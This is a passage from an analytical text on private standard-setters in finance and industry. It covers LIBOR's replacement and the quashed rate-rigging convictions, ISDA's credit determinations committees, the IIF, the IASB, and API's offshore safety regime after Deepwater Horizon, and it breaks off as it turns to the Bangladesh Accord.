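A subsidiary of NYSE Euronext, a stock exchange company that became part of Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), won the 2013 tender. ICE got the rights to run LIBOR for £1 in 2014, according to Medlin. Meanwhile, the EU extended its market-abuse rules to benchmarks and then passed the 2016 regulation that also governs Euribor.

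Even with a better administrator, an honest submitter often had few transactions on which to base an answer, because banks had largely stopped lending to one another without collateral. In 2014 the Financial Stability Board recommended new benchmarks based on actual transactions. The Federal Reserve convened a committee of large banks and officials to find one for the dollar, and in June 2017 the committee chose SOFR, which measures the cost of overnight loans secured by US government debt.

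Central banks run most of the replacements that Medlin lists:

| LIBOR currency | Replacement | Type of overnight borrowing | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| US dollar | SOFR | Secured | Federal Reserve Bank of New York |
| Sterling | SONIA | Unsecured | Bank of England |
| Euro | €STR | Unsecured | European Central Bank |
| Swiss franc | SARON | Secured | SIX Swiss Exchange (private) |
| Yen | TONAR | Unsecured | Bank of Japan |

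In July 2017 Andrew Bailey, head of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor in regulating market conduct, announced that it would not compel banks to contribute to LIBOR after 2021. Users were slow to believe him. Each firm had reason to wait for the others to switch, so contracts based on dollar LIBOR kept growing, reaching an estimated $223 trillion by early 2021. American regulators had warned banks in November 2020 that writing new LIBOR contracts after 2021 could bring regulatory action. In March 2021 the FCA confirmed that most LIBOR rates would end that December and the main dollar rates in June 2023.

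Sources give different dates for the end of LIBOR because it ended in stages. Medlin treats 30 June 2023 as the effective end. The FCA's plan allowed old contracts to use artificial substitute rates after that date. City AM's *City traders' Libor rate-rigging criminal convictions quashed by Supreme Court* (2025) dates the permanent retirement to October 2024.

Medlin argues instead that the United States wanted to stop depending on a privately run foreign benchmark that affected American mortgages and could interfere with the Fed's policy. American officials pressed for international principles that LIBOR could not meet, and the fines they imposed fell mainly on European banks. SOFR put the dollar benchmark under the New York Fed, whereas a reformed LIBOR would have remained under British jurisdiction.

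This explains why officials replaced LIBOR after they had already reformed it, which Verdier's account does not. It is less convincing as an explanation of LIBOR's closure, since a British authority announced the closure and London lost the most from it. Medlin thinks the scandal had weakened British regulators' position. The shortage of real transactions would also have given them a reason to close LIBOR without American pressure.

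### The convictions that courts overturned

Verdier counts the criminal cases against individuals as part of the public response. His main example is Tom Hayes, a former trader at UBS and Citigroup, whom an English court sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2015. An appeal court reduced the sentence to 11 years, and Hayes served about half of it.

The UK Supreme Court quashed Hayes's conviction on 23 July 2025, together with that of Carlo Palombo, a former Barclays trader convicted over Euribor. Hayes had admitted asking for submissions that would help his trading, but said he wanted only figures within the range a submitter could honestly give. The trial judge told the jury that any thought of trading advantage made a submission dishonest as a matter of law. According to the summary of *R (Respondent) v Hayes (Appellant); R (Respondent) v Palombo (Appellant)* (2025), the jury should have decided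 for itself whether the figures reflected the submitters' real opinions. The court found "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes, but did not think such a jury would have been bound to convict.

On 7 October 2026, the Court of Appeal also quashed the convictions of five former Barclays employees, whose appeals the prosecutor, the Serious Fraud Office, did not oppose. Two days later, it quashed the conviction of Christian Bittar, a former Deutsche Bank trader who had pleaded guilty to rigging Euribor, although the office had opposed his appeal. The office had prosecuted 20 people. Eleven were acquitted and nine convicted, and courts have now overturned eight of the nine convictions, according to Arab News' *London court quashes rate-rigging conviction of ex-Deutsche Bank trader Bittar* (2026). Only the conviction of Peter Johnson, who also pleaded guilty,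 still stands. The Serious Fraud Office's *Response to Supreme Court judgment* (2025) calls his conviction safe, but it had said the same of Bittar's.

The convictions of individuals are therefore no longer good evidence that public authorities successfully enforced LIBOR's rules. The rest of Verdier's account is less affected. The banks' settlements did not depend on the English trials. The first trial took place in 2015, after Parliament had legislated and ICE had taken over, so quashing the verdicts does not change why officials acted in 2012.

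The rulings also make the BBA's standard look worse. Suppose the bank at 3.12% could honestly defend any figure from 3.08% to 3.12%. If a trader persuades it to choose 3.08%, LIBOR falls by half a basis point, which is worth $125,000 on the same $10 billion, and nobody has necessarily given an answer they believe to be false. Stricter enforcement could not have removed this problem, because the BBA was asking for an opinion from people whose employers could profit from the answer. Basing the benchmark on actual transactions removes much more of it.

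### Private resilience or public takeover?

Delimatsis emphasises that after one private body failed, LIBOR went to another. He adds that only three of the nineteen members of the new administrator's oversight committee represented regulators, and that these three came from central banks and had no vote. His reading is reasonable for the period up to 2014, but later events count against it.

Committee membership is weak evidence of who was in charge, however. The administrator was chosen by public tender, a new law governed its work, and the FCA could compel banks to contribute. Many users did not want LIBOR to end, and Medlin reports that a group of market participants advising the Financial Stability Board concluded in 2014 that reforming it would be the smoothest course. The FCA still decided not to keep LIBOR going after 2021, and officials closed it. Four of the five replacements in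 the table have public administrators. Verdier's reading fits the whole period better.

Private firms still had a large part in the change and kept much of the drafting, though public authorities had the final say over whether LIBOR would continue. Big banks sat on the committee that selected SOFR, and ISDA, the derivatives trade association, wrote the amendment that added replacement terms to old contracts. Some of the standard clauses for loans and bonds left the choice of a new rate to a "Relevant Governmental Body". Verdier sees this as a remarkable transfer of power to the public sector, since it let officials change the terms of a vast number of private contracts.

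A single case can disprove the claim that governments never take authority back from private bodies after a crisis, but it can't show how often they do. Between 2008 and 2012 the panic eased, enforcers obtained confessions, and real lending between banks continued to shrink, and one case can't separate the effects of these changes. Verdier warns that banks might have resisted a public takeover of a benchmark based on a healthy market, and that prosecutors can intervene only when the failure looks like a crime.

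Barclays admitted misconduct over both LIBOR and Euribor in the same settlement, and British prosecutors charged traders over both. But EMMI, a private association, still runs Euribor, so manipulation and prosecution were not enough for a public body to take over a benchmark. One possible reason is that euro-area authorities could regulate Euribor themselves, whereas the Federal Reserve had no authority over the London association whose rate was used to set interest on American loans.

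## Institutional records of financial rule-makers

The British Bankers' Association lost control of LIBOR, but several other private rule-makers in finance kept most of their work through the same years. ISDA still writes the contracts that derivatives traders use, the Institute of International Finance still represents banks that lend to governments, and the International Accounting Standards Board still writes accounting rules. The Public Oversight Board monitored American auditors until it closed in 2002.

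Charters, rulebooks and consultation papers are good evidence of what each body does and who can overrule it, but weaker evidence of whether its rules change what firms do.

### ISDA's contract and bankruptcy law

In a swap, two parties agree to exchange payments, for example a fixed interest rate for a variable one. Until the mid-1980s, banks mostly negotiated the legal terms of each swap separately. ISDA started in 1985 as an association of swap dealers, the large banks that stand between the two sides of a trade. It published its first standard master agreements in 1987, according to Awrey.

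Two firms sign a Master Agreement once, and each new trade needs only a short confirmation of its commercial terms. To amend agreements already in force, ISDA publishes a protocol, which changes the contract between any two firms that both sign it. If 500 firms all trade with one another, one protocol replaces 124,750 separate negotiations.

The agreement also treats all the trades between two firms as a single relationship, which matters most when one of them fails. Suppose a failed bank owes a client $60 million on some swaps, the client owes the bank $50 million on others, and the bank's creditors recover 40% of their claims. If the law keeps the trades separate, the client pays its $50 million in full but recovers only $24 million, so it loses $36 million. With close-out netting, the client ends the trades and claims only the $10 million difference, so it recovers $4 million and loses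 $6 million. The $30 million that the client saves would otherwise have gone to the bank's other creditors.

A contract between two firms cannot bind their other creditors, so ISDA needed legislation. It wrote a Model Netting Act, and Awrey reports that by November 2014 at least forty jurisdictions had passed netting laws based on ISDA's guidance. These laws exempt derivatives from the freeze that bankruptcy imposes on other creditors. ISDA's most valuable rule therefore depends on legislation that ISDA helped shape.

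ISDA's 2014 Resolution Stay Protocol made the contract change that officials had wanted after 2008. Large banks agreed to wait, usually for no more than two days, before closing out their trades with a failing bank, so that the authorities would have time to rescue it or wind it down. In 2017 American regulators required the largest banks to include similar terms in their contracts. ISDA had campaigned for the right to close out trades immediately, and although it still drafted the clause suspending that right, officials had decided what the clause must achieve.

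### What clearing laws took and gave

After the crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the EMIR regulation in the EU required many standard swaps to go through clearing houses, so dealers could no longer keep these trades between themselves and their clients. Each party to a cleared trade has a contract with the clearing house instead of with the other party, and the clearing house collects collateral from both. Its rulebook governs collateral and default, which the two firms would otherwise have settled in their ISDA documents.

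The laws that reduced dealers' choice of how to trade also increased the market's need for ISDA's uniform contract definitions. A clearing house might owe $60 million if a company defaults, and be owed $60 million by other firms in the same event. If one court found that the company had defaulted and another found that it had not, the clearing house might have to pay without being able to collect. In *Strengthening DC Governance*, ISDA's chief executive, O'Malia (2025), argues that nobody could clear these contracts, called credit default swaps, without a single ruling for the whole industry. He has an interest in the argument, but it is sound.

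### Who decides that a borrower has defaulted

A credit default swap works much like insurance on a debt. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out after a "credit event", such as a bankruptcy, a missed payment or certain kinds of restructuring. If the borrower's bonds then trade at 70 cents on the dollar, the buyer of $10 million of protection receives $3 million.

Most early credit default swaps required the buyer to hand over the bonds. Just before the car-parts maker Delphi went bankrupt in 2005, the swaps on its debt exceeded the debt itself by nearly 13 to 1, so there were far too few bonds to deliver. ISDA began to organise auctions that set a single price, which let sellers pay in cash. The parties still had to agree that a credit event had taken place. Usually the dealer in the trade decided, and a client who disagreed could go to a third party, typically another dealer.

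In April 2009, ISDA's "Big Bang" Protocol made the auctions standard and gave these decisions to five regional determinations committees. A committee's ruling applies to every contract that incorporates the protocol, unless the two parties agree otherwise. Awrey describes the original design, in which each committee had 15 voting members: eight global dealers, two regional dealers and five investment firms. The most important rulings, including whether a credit event has occurred, need 80% of the votes. If no position reaches 80%, three outside reviewers hear the arguments. All three must agree to overturn a position that won more than 60% of the committee's votes, but two are enough if support was lower.

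The ten dealers could not win such a vote alone, because they needed 12 votes. But with their 67%, only a unanimous panel could overrule them. The committees have since shrunk, according to *DC Secretary Announces Annual Determinations Committees Outcome* (2026), a notice from DC Administration Services, the company that acts as their secretary. The table compares the original design with the committee for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, assuming that every member votes.

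| | Original design | From 29 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealers | 10 | 8 |
| Investment firms | 5 | 3 |
| Votes needed for 80% | 12 | 9 |
| Dealers' share of the votes | 67% | 73% |
| Investment firms the dealers must win over | 2 | 1 |

Two clearing houses also belong to the committee, but the notice lists them separately from the voting members.

### Are the rulings biased?

A committee member may hold swaps that gain or lose money depending on the committee's ruling. A bank that has sold a net $500 million of protection on a borrower whose bonds trade at 60 cents on the dollar would lose $200 million if the committee ruled that a credit event had occurred. Awrey fears that dealers will "vote their book", or trade a favourable vote now for one later. When he wrote in 2014, the rules allowed the removal of an outside reviewer with a conflict of interest but did not require members to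 separate their committee delegates from their traders. ISDA did not monitor whether members complied with the rules. Members were liable only for gross negligence, fraud or wilful misconduct.

Awrey concedes he cannot show that any member has done this, because the necessary information is unlikely to be public. He argues by analogy to LIBOR, where essentially the same banks exploited a similar conflict of interest.

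Part of his criticism is out of date. Since 2016, the rules have required delegates to be independent of business lines such as credit trading and lending, and firms must have written procedures for handling conflicts. Delegates may still know how much their firm stands to win or lose, according to *CDS market revamp aims to fix the (de)faults*.

Defenders of the committees reply that traders need one answer quickly. ISDA calculated in March 2012 that over the previous ten credit events, the committees had deliberated for an average of one day in the Americas and three in Europe. That month, the European committee ruled that Greece had triggered the swaps on its debt by using new clauses to force a restructuring on its bondholders. Separate lawsuits over the same question could have lasted months and produced contradictory answers. However, the committees took almost 20 months to settle one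 question about a subsidiary of Royal Bank of Scotland.

Few votes have fallen short of the 80% majority. This is some evidence against a plot by the dealers, because reaching 80% on a full committee requires at least two investment firms to vote with them. But those firms may have held similar positions to the dealers.

In 2024, the law firm Linklaters reviewed the committees for ISDA. It found them effective overall and did not suggest that conflicts of interest had influenced any decision. But ISDA had asked it not to examine the substance of past decisions, according to Linklaters' *DC Review Report* (2024). The review relied mainly on feedback from nine committee members, five regulators, two clearing houses and a few other firms, according to Kramer Levin's *ISDA Opens Consultation on Credit Derivatives DC Review*. It is better evidence that these respondents wanted to keep the committees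 than that the rulings were right. Regulators could test Awrey's charge more directly by comparing members' votes, which are public, with the positions they held on the day of each vote.

### Reform without a scandal

ISDA ordered the review because of falling membership, not a disputed ruling, according to IFR's *Regulators keen to make CDS panel 'completely independent'* (2025). Linklaters recommended up to three independent members, one of whom would be the chair, and a way to refer hard questions to an independent panel. It also recommended that the committees give reasons for their important decisions, that a levy on trades replace the system in which dealers paid all the costs, and that a separate body take over the committees' rulebook.

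ISDA (2024) reported broad market support for the independent members and the separate body, though a significant minority objected to some of the other proposals. Only the committees could change their own rules, so they had to vote to give up some of their power. They did so in July 2025, when they created the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee.

The new Credit Derivatives Governance Committee can change the rules by a supermajority after a 30-day public consultation. Its *GC Charter February 2026 Version* (2026) bars it from discussing or acting on any question pending before a determinations committee. In July 2026 it had 18 member firms (Credit Derivatives Governance Committee, 2026): eight banks, five investment firms and five companies that provide clearing, data or other market services.

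Eight of those 18 firms also vote on the European determinations committee, which has 11 voters. The reform therefore separates writing rules from deciding cases more than it separates the firms that do each, although the firms send different people. Only lawyers may sit on a determinations committee, according to IFR. The Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees describe the governance members, who now help to write the rules those lawyers apply, as senior staff from areas that include sales and trading.

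Moving the rulebook also meant that the determinations committees could no longer adjust a rule during a live default, and governance members generally supported restoring a limited power to do so, according to the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *GC Meeting February 2026 Minutes* (2026). In April the governance members put three rule changes out for public comment, including one on more detailed explanations of rulings.

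In June 2026, ISDA (2026) announced that S&P Global Market Intelligence, a data company, would become the committees' administrator. ISDA's general counsel said the company would help to implement "agreed structural changes", such as a move towards a decision-making body without market participants. However, in the Credit Derivatives Governance Committee's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the Appointment of S&P Global Market Intelligence* (2026), the governance members answered "No" when asked whether major structural changes had already been approved. S&P Global was among the 18 governance members in July, and the published answers do not mention whether its representative took part in the choice of administrator.

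Simon Firth, who led the Linklaters review, told ISDA's annual meeting in May 2025 that regulators "would like to see a completely independent DC". Another lawyer at the meeting warned that retired English judges are not easy or cheap to find. The April 2026 list of committee members, published more than two years after the review began, includes no independent members, and regulators have so far pressed for change without imposing it.

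ISDA says it neither controls the committees' rules nor takes part in their decisions, but it writes the contracts that make those decisions binding. The largest trading firms, rather than ISDA or a public authority, still decide when a borrower has defaulted.

### A creditors' association that ran out of crises

The Institute of International Finance nearly lost its purpose when a crisis ended. Banks founded it in 1983, after Mexico, Brazil and other countries struggled to repay their foreign loans. Those governments gave financial data to the International Monetary Fund in confidence, and the leading banks kept their analyses to themselves. The Institute collected and shared information that many lenders lacked.

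By the end of the 1980s, the IMF was releasing more data, and the Brady Plan of 1989 had resolved much of the debt crisis. *Evolution and Resilience in Banking and Finance* (Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz, 2023) reports that full membership fell from 167 in 1987 to 135 in 1991. The number of American banks fell from 40 in 1987 to 18 in 1993.

The Institute's managers sought new members among large investment banks, which wanted influence over what would follow the first Basel Accord, the 1988 agreement on international bank rules. The managers broadened the mission statement in 1990, created a working group on bank capital in 1991 and recruited Charles Dallara, a long-time US Treasury official. The Institute could gather confidential information about how banks modelled their risks, which the Basel Committee had trouble getting. This helped banks win a role for their own risk models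 in the second accord. According to the political economists Newman and Posner, whose work the chapter draws on, the managers began changing the Institute on their own initiative rather than in response to industry pressure. The Institute now has over 450 members.

The Institute began to endorse and write standards about a decade later. In the early 2000s, senior IMF officials proposed a procedure similar to bankruptcy for governments that could not pay their debts. The Institute and several other associations opposed it in a joint paper in 2002. The proposal needed approval from members holding 85% of the IMF's votes, so the United States, with 17.14%, could block it alone. According to Sean Hagan, then the IMF's general counsel, the United States did so largely because of the associations' opposition.

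As an alternative, the associations offered collective action clauses, the majority-vote terms that countries had been slow to put in their bonds. One group of creditors proposed a 95% threshold, which would have let anyone holding slightly more than $50 million of a $1 billion bond block a deal. The Institute endorsed another association's model clause with an 85% threshold, which raised the blocking stake to slightly more than $150 million.

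The Institute had a larger role in the *Principles for Stable Capital Flows and Fair Debt Restructuring* of 2004, which it developed with the Banque de France. Governments and creditors who follow this voluntary code share information, negotiate in good faith and treat creditors fairly. The Institute provides the secretariat for the two groups that monitor the code, so every new debt crisis brings it work.

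Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that standards helped the Institute remain relevant. The claim is persuasive for government debt, where a private alternative helped defeat the IMF's public proposal. This is close to what Delimatsis's theory predicts, though the United States refused to support the IMF's plan more because the industry resisted it than because of the merits of the clauses. Standards cannot explain the Institute's recovery in the 1990s because they came later, and new members and work on bank regulation explain it better.

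The pandemic tested the voluntary approach. In April 2020, the G20 governments offered to suspend debt payments from the poorest countries and asked private creditors to do the same through the Institute. The Institute first supported the idea, but in May it insisted that participation be wholly voluntary. Private creditors then contributed very little. The 46 countries that received a suspension still had to pay private creditors $6.94 billion between May and December, according to the campaign group European Network on Debt and Development. That was $1.64 billion more than the $5.3 billion that governments had let them postpone.

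Public lenders provided most of the relief, while private lenders continued to collect payments. Debtors rarely asked private creditors for relief. A survey by the Institute in June found no requests, and by September countries had approached only four private creditors. Delimatsis and colleagues accept that this partly explains why private lenders kept collecting, but they also blame the creditors' insistence on deciding case by case. The Institute remained central to the negotiations.

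### Accounting rules under pressure

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes rules that the EU and many other jurisdictions require listed companies to use. Governments can pressure the IASB because they choose whether to adopt each rule.

In October 2008, the European Union pressed the International Accounting Standards Board to change its rules on how banks classify assets. Banks had to value the assets they held for trading at market prices, which were collapsing. American rules let banks move such assets into another category in rare circumstances, but the international rules did not. On 7 October, EU finance ministers asked for European banks to have the same option, and the European Commission prepared to change the rule in EU law if the Board did not act. On 13 October, the Board made the change without its usual public consultation. It also let banks backdate the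 transfers to 1 July.

Suppose a bank held a bond worth €90 on 1 July and €70 at the end of September. Under the old rule, it reported a loss of €20 for the quarter. Under the new rule, if the borrower was not in trouble, the bank could move the bond into the category for loans with effect from 1 July, keep its value at €90 and report no loss, even though the bond was still worth €70.

The IASB had written the change, but the ministers had decided its content. The Monitoring Board, the IASB's public overseer since 2009, included the European Commission and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) among its members. It approves the trustees of the foundation that runs the IASB, and those trustees appoint the people who write the standards. The Monitoring Board cannot write or veto a standard itself. This arrangement may protect the IASB from sudden demands by a single government, or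 it may give officials a permanent means of influence. It would not have stopped the EU from threatening to change its own law.

The crisis also exposed a fault that the emergency change did not correct. A bank could record a loss on a loan only when it had evidence that something had already gone wrong, even if it expected many borrowers to default later. The IASB replaced this incurred-loss rule with an expected-loss rule in IFRS 9, which it completed in 2014 and which took effect in 2018. A bank now records, from the start of a loan, the loss it expects from defaults in the next 12 months. If the risk of default rises significantly, it records the loss it expects over the whole life of the loan.

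In this invented example, a bank has €10 million of loans and would lose 40% of any amount in default. The example leaves out interest, and no borrower has yet shown signs of trouble.

| Situation | Incurred-loss rule | Expected-loss rule |
|---|---|---|
| New loans, with 1% likely to default within a year | €0 | €40,000 |
| Forecasts worsen significantly, with 8% likely to default over the life of the loans | €0 | €320,000 |

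The newer rule makes banks recognise losses earlier, but it depends on their own forecasts. A bank that expects 5% of the loans to default instead of 8% records a loss of €200,000 instead of €320,000, and an auditor may find it hard to prove that the lower forecast is unreasonable. The Board took six days to give banks relief and about six years to finish the newer rule, though the rule was a much bigger job.

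### Why American auditors lost their own overseer

The American accounting profession set up the Public Oversight Board in 1977 to oversee a system in which audit firms reviewed one another's work. The profession paid for the Board, which could not punish firms. In December 2001, the energy company Enron collapsed after hiding debts and inflating profits in accounts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The SEC's chairman proposed a new oversight body in January 2002 without consulting the Board, and within days the Board's members voted to close it.

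In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The board writes auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The SEC appoints its members and must approve its rules and budget, and listed companies fund it through a compulsory fee. It is legally a private non-profit corporation, but the profession does not control it. In 2003, the board adopted the profession's existing auditing standards as its starting point, so much of the private text stayed in use after the private overseer had closed and the profession had lost the right to write the standards.

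After both Enron and the banking crisis, critics complained that companies had reported better results than they really had. American auditors lost their own system of oversight, while the IASB received a supervisor. Legal jurisdiction explains much of the difference. Congress could regulate every auditor of a company listed in the United States, and the SEC already had authority over those companies' accounts. No legislature has similar power over all the countries that use international accounting rules. A government that replaced the IASB at home would have split the common standard and made its own companies harder to compare with foreign ones.

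The two bodies also did different work. Congress could reassign the job of checking auditors without changing how companies prepared their accounts. The IASB writes accounting rules, so replacing it would have disrupted everyone who prepares or reads accounts based on them.

Politics mattered too. In 2002 legislators wanted tougher treatment of auditors, and the fraud at the telecoms company WorldCom, revealed that June, weakened the profession's case further. In October 2008 European ministers wanted more lenient treatment of banks, and the IASB granted it within a week. If it had refused, they would have had more reason to take over its work, so its survival is a poor measure of its independence.

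If this explanation is right, the determinations committees are easier to replace than ISDA's contracts. A panel of retired judges could rule on defaults under the existing definitions, and traders would not have to rewrite their swaps. A regulator would still have to persuade or compel the market to accept the panel's rulings everywhere, because rival panels would bring back the conflicting decisions that the committees have prevented since 2009.

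## Inquiries into accidents and abuse: oil drilling, garment factories and doping

Investigators of accidents and abuse start with the harm, such as dead workers, spilled oil or swapped urine samples, and work back to the standards that should have prevented it.

The American Petroleum Institute (API) faced an inquiry after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and had more regulatory work afterwards than before. Clothing brands and trade unions set up a strict system of factory inspections after the Rana Plaza building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, but a court ended their control of it. The World Anti-Doping Agency increased its control over laboratories and national agencies after a Russian doping scandal, while the International Olympic Committee kept most of its power over the agency.

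### How API kept its safety standard voluntary

API began in 1919 as a trade association for the American oil industry, and it published its first standard, on the threads of drill pipe, in 1924. It has since written nearly 700 standards and recommended practices, and national oil regulators use them more than those of any other body. API has about 600 member companies and lobbies governments on their behalf.

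In 1990 a panel of the US National Research Council criticised the government's detailed rules for offshore drilling. It thought the rules had pushed companies into a "compliance mentality", in which they met the requirements without looking for other dangers. The panel recommended a more systematic approach to safety, in which a company identifies its own hazards, writes procedures to control them, trains its staff and checks that the procedures work.

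In 1991 the Minerals Management Service, then the regulator, began to draft a compulsory rule along these lines. API asked it to wait while API wrote its own standard. The Service agreed and took part in the drafting, and in 1993 API published Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75) as voluntary guidance. The next year, the Service announced that following RP 75 met the spirit of its own plan, according to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which later took over the regulation of offshore safety.

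The Service tried again in 2006. It had concluded from accident records that most offshore incidents came from failures in one or more of four areas: hazards analysis, operating procedures, mechanical integrity (keeping equipment fit for use) and management of change (checking the risks of an alteration before making it). In June 2009 it proposed to make only those four compulsory. API objected that the industry had a good safety record, that each company needed a programme suited to its own culture, and that a detailed plan on paper would not make anyone safer. Later audits showed that API was right about paper plans, but the system it was defending did not require companies to have any plan.

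The Service's retreat in favour of RP 75 comes close to supporting Delimatsis's theory. But API first held off the government's rule 19 years before Deepwater Horizon, so it did not need a disaster to do so.

### The government's rule and API's new centre

The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded off Louisiana on 20 April 2010. Eleven workers died, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico over the next 86 days. In October the government made all of RP 75 compulsory, including many parts that it had left out of its proposal the year before. API had opposed a compulsory safety-management standard, but the one the government imposed was written by API.

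The National Commission that investigated the spill found that API's role as the industry's main lobbyist undermined its standard-setting. Industry officials said API's safety standards had failed to reflect the industry's best practice, and that the government's reliance on them had weakened federal regulation as a whole. The Commission urged the industry to create a safety body like the one American nuclear operators run. It insisted that this body be separate from API, whose culture it considered unsuited to the task.

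In March 2011, API created the Center for Offshore Safety within one of its own divisions. API approves the Center's board members, charter and annual plans, and reviews the documents the Center issues. Oil producers, drilling contractors, service companies and industry associations fill the board, which has no seats for offshore workers.

The Center soon found a role in checking compliance with the government's rule, which at first let companies use their own staff as auditors. BSEE found that these auditors used such different methods and report formats that it could not judge how well many of the programmes worked. In 2012 the Center began to accredit audit firms and published standards for their work. In April 2013 BSEE required every operator (the company responsible for a drilling or production site) to use an outside audit firm accredited by a body that BSEE had approved. It also wrote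 three of the Center's documents into the regulations. In June 2015 BSEE recognised the Center as an accreditation body (*Information to Lessees (ITL) and Operators of Federal Oil and Gas Leases*, 2015). According to World Oil (2022), it was still the only one seven years later.

The 2013 rule drew on API's work, but BSEE added requirements that RP 75 lacked, including every worker's right to stop dangerous work and a plan for involving employees in the safety programme.

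Cafaggi's account fits the first months after the spill, when the government imposed its rule before API had created the Center. Delimatsis's account fits the following years better, because the Center began to accredit auditors before BSEE gave it any formal role, and BSEE then built the regulations around the Center's work. API thus gained a role in monitoring that it did not have before the spill.

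By March 2021 the Center had 18 members: 11 operators, three drilling contractors and four service companies. About 60 operators and 17 drilling contractors were working in US federal waters, so fewer than one in five of each group belonged. The Center had lost two members since 2016. The annual fee and the duty to share audit data may have discouraged companies from joining.

The Center's low membership did not limit its reach. Where its documents refer to member companies, BSEE's regulations apply those references to every operator, according to the government's online text, eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*. Unlike the voluntary programmes in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, the Center did not have to recruit nearly the whole industry, because BSEE's rule also covered companies that did not join.

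### What the audits found

Operators must have their programmes audited every three years. BSEE reviewed 60 audits from the round that ended in early 2017. Of the auditors' findings, 47% were deficiencies, 28% were opportunities for improvement and 25% were good practices. Six of the 17 parts of the safety programme accounted for 60% of the deficiencies.

An analysis of 52 programmes from the next round, which ended in 2019, found that five of the same six parts accounted for more than 60% of the deficiencies: safe work practices, mechanical integrity, hazards analysis, operating procedures and management of change. The last four are the areas that the regulator had wanted to make compulsory in 2009 because it blamed them for most incidents.

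According to the analysis, the programmes were nevertheless becoming more mature, and auditors may record more deficiencies in these parts because there is more in them to check. Every operator in the analysis had written a programme, but half of the deficiencies arose because companies had not put their own policies and procedures into practice, which bears out API's warning about paper plans.

The percentages are a weak measure of safety. Suppose an auditor records 10 deficiencies and 10 good practices on a platform, so deficiencies make up 50% of the findings. Three years later, a more thorough auditor records the same 10 deficiencies and 20 good practices. The share of deficiencies falls to 33%, though nobody has corrected anything.

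There is better evidence that the Center improved the audits themselves. BSEE had been unable to draw firm conclusions from many of the first audits. It credited the Center with holding auditors to common standards and report formats, which made the audits more consistent and let BSEE examine the findings in more depth. The analysis of the 2019 round found that the reports had improved again.

But auditors can be consistent without checking what matters most. These auditors worked through the 17 parts of each programme with a checklist, a practice close to the one the National Research Council's panel had criticised in 1990. BSEE wanted future audits to concentrate on the riskiest operations, and had to repeat much of this advice in its next analysis, *SEMS successes, challenges and recommendations based on analysis*. That report suggested that auditors spend less time on how companies design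 their programmes and more on whether they apply them effectively. It also recommended that every company identify the root causes of its deficiencies.

### Who checks the Center?

Several later investigations questioned whether the Center could be objective while API controlled it. The US Chemical Safety Board warned that the system could decline into ineffective self-regulation unless BSEE judged the quality of the audits itself. Because BSEE does not normally carry out the audits, its staff also have fewer chances to develop expertise.

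In the book by Delimatsis and colleagues, Cafaggi accepts that one organisation can perform several regulatory tasks if safeguards keep its divisions independent. The offshore regulations require the accreditation body to avoid conflicts of interest with the auditors it accredits, but they do not protect the Center from API, which can reject its plans and its choice of board members.

The auditors' independence from the operators is also limited. According to eCFR, the leader of an audit team must not be affiliated with the operator, but the other members may be the operator's own staff. On that wording alone, staff could outnumber the unaffiliated leader.

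BSEE can audit the Center, change the list of facilities that an operator proposes to audit, reject a plan for correcting deficiencies, or carry out an audit itself, but the regulations set no penalty for an accreditation body that does its work badly.

BSEE's known enforcement actions against operators mostly concern missing documents and missed deadlines. In November 2013 it cited 12 operators. It ordered five to halt operations because they had not submitted audit plans and audits. The other seven had not finished their audits on time. BSEE's 2019 enforcement policy also deals mainly with failures to submit documents. BSEE may have acted against more serious failings, but its public list of violations omits the reasons.

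BSEE published only limited information about the audits between 2015 and 2019, and the analysis of the 2019 round appeared on its website without a date or a named author. The Center published its own study of 47 audits, using data from which BSEE had removed the operators' names. The Center's members analysed the audits again in 2023, according to OTC, an offshore industry conference. These studies made the system more open, but they left companies to interpret the results of audits they were subject to.

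The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine took a more favourable view, concluding that the Center was making important contributions to offshore safety, including by sharing information about accidents. They also thought that every offshore company should take part in an industry safety institute.

### API's position in 2026

API's standards have since become a larger part of American law. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a rule that took effect on 10 August, made 23 more industry standards compulsory and updated 40 others. API and three other organisations wrote them. Most cover oil and gas measurement, and only nine cover safety. BSEE expected no extra costs because companies already used the standards. If so, the rule should change little in practice, though it may stop companies from abandoning the standards.

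API can't change the law by issuing a new edition of a standard, because each regulation adopts only the edition it names. API published the fourth edition of RP 75 in December 2019, but BSEE says on its website that it has yet to begin formally evaluating it. The regulations in force in August 2026 still cite RP 75 under its earlier title. Meanwhile, the Center for Offshore Safety offers certificates based on the fourth edition to offshore wind companies and to operators outside US waters.

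The government is also reversing one of its own reforms. A single agency, the Minerals Management Service, once leased the seabed and regulated offshore safety. In 2011 the government gave leasing to the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management and safety to BSEE. The Department of the Interior (2026) announced in April that it would recombine the two, and promised to keep all existing protections. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that in July Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order creating the Marine Minerals Administration.

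The Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* lists greater efficiency and better oversight among the aims of merging the offshore agencies. Opponents see the merger as a return to the old conflict of interest, which NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* calls dangerous. In Holland & Knight's *Shrunken Offshore Energy Regulator Faces an Outsize Challenge* (2026), energy lawyer Jim Noe attributes the merger to a long-discussed effort to improve efficiency, not to pressure from oil companies.

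After the spill, the government separated safety from leasing in its own agencies, while API kept its safety centre in the same organisation as its lobbyists. Fifteen years later, API's arrangement has outlasted that separation. The merged agency may supervise the auditors as closely as BSEE did, but its leaders will also be responsible for leasing the seabed to the companies being audited.

### How the Bangladesh Accord made factories carry out repairs

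Rana Plaza collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them women who made clothes for export. Auditors had checked two of the building's factories against an international business code. The Bangladeshi government had fewer than 100 labour inspectors for more than 24,000 factories.

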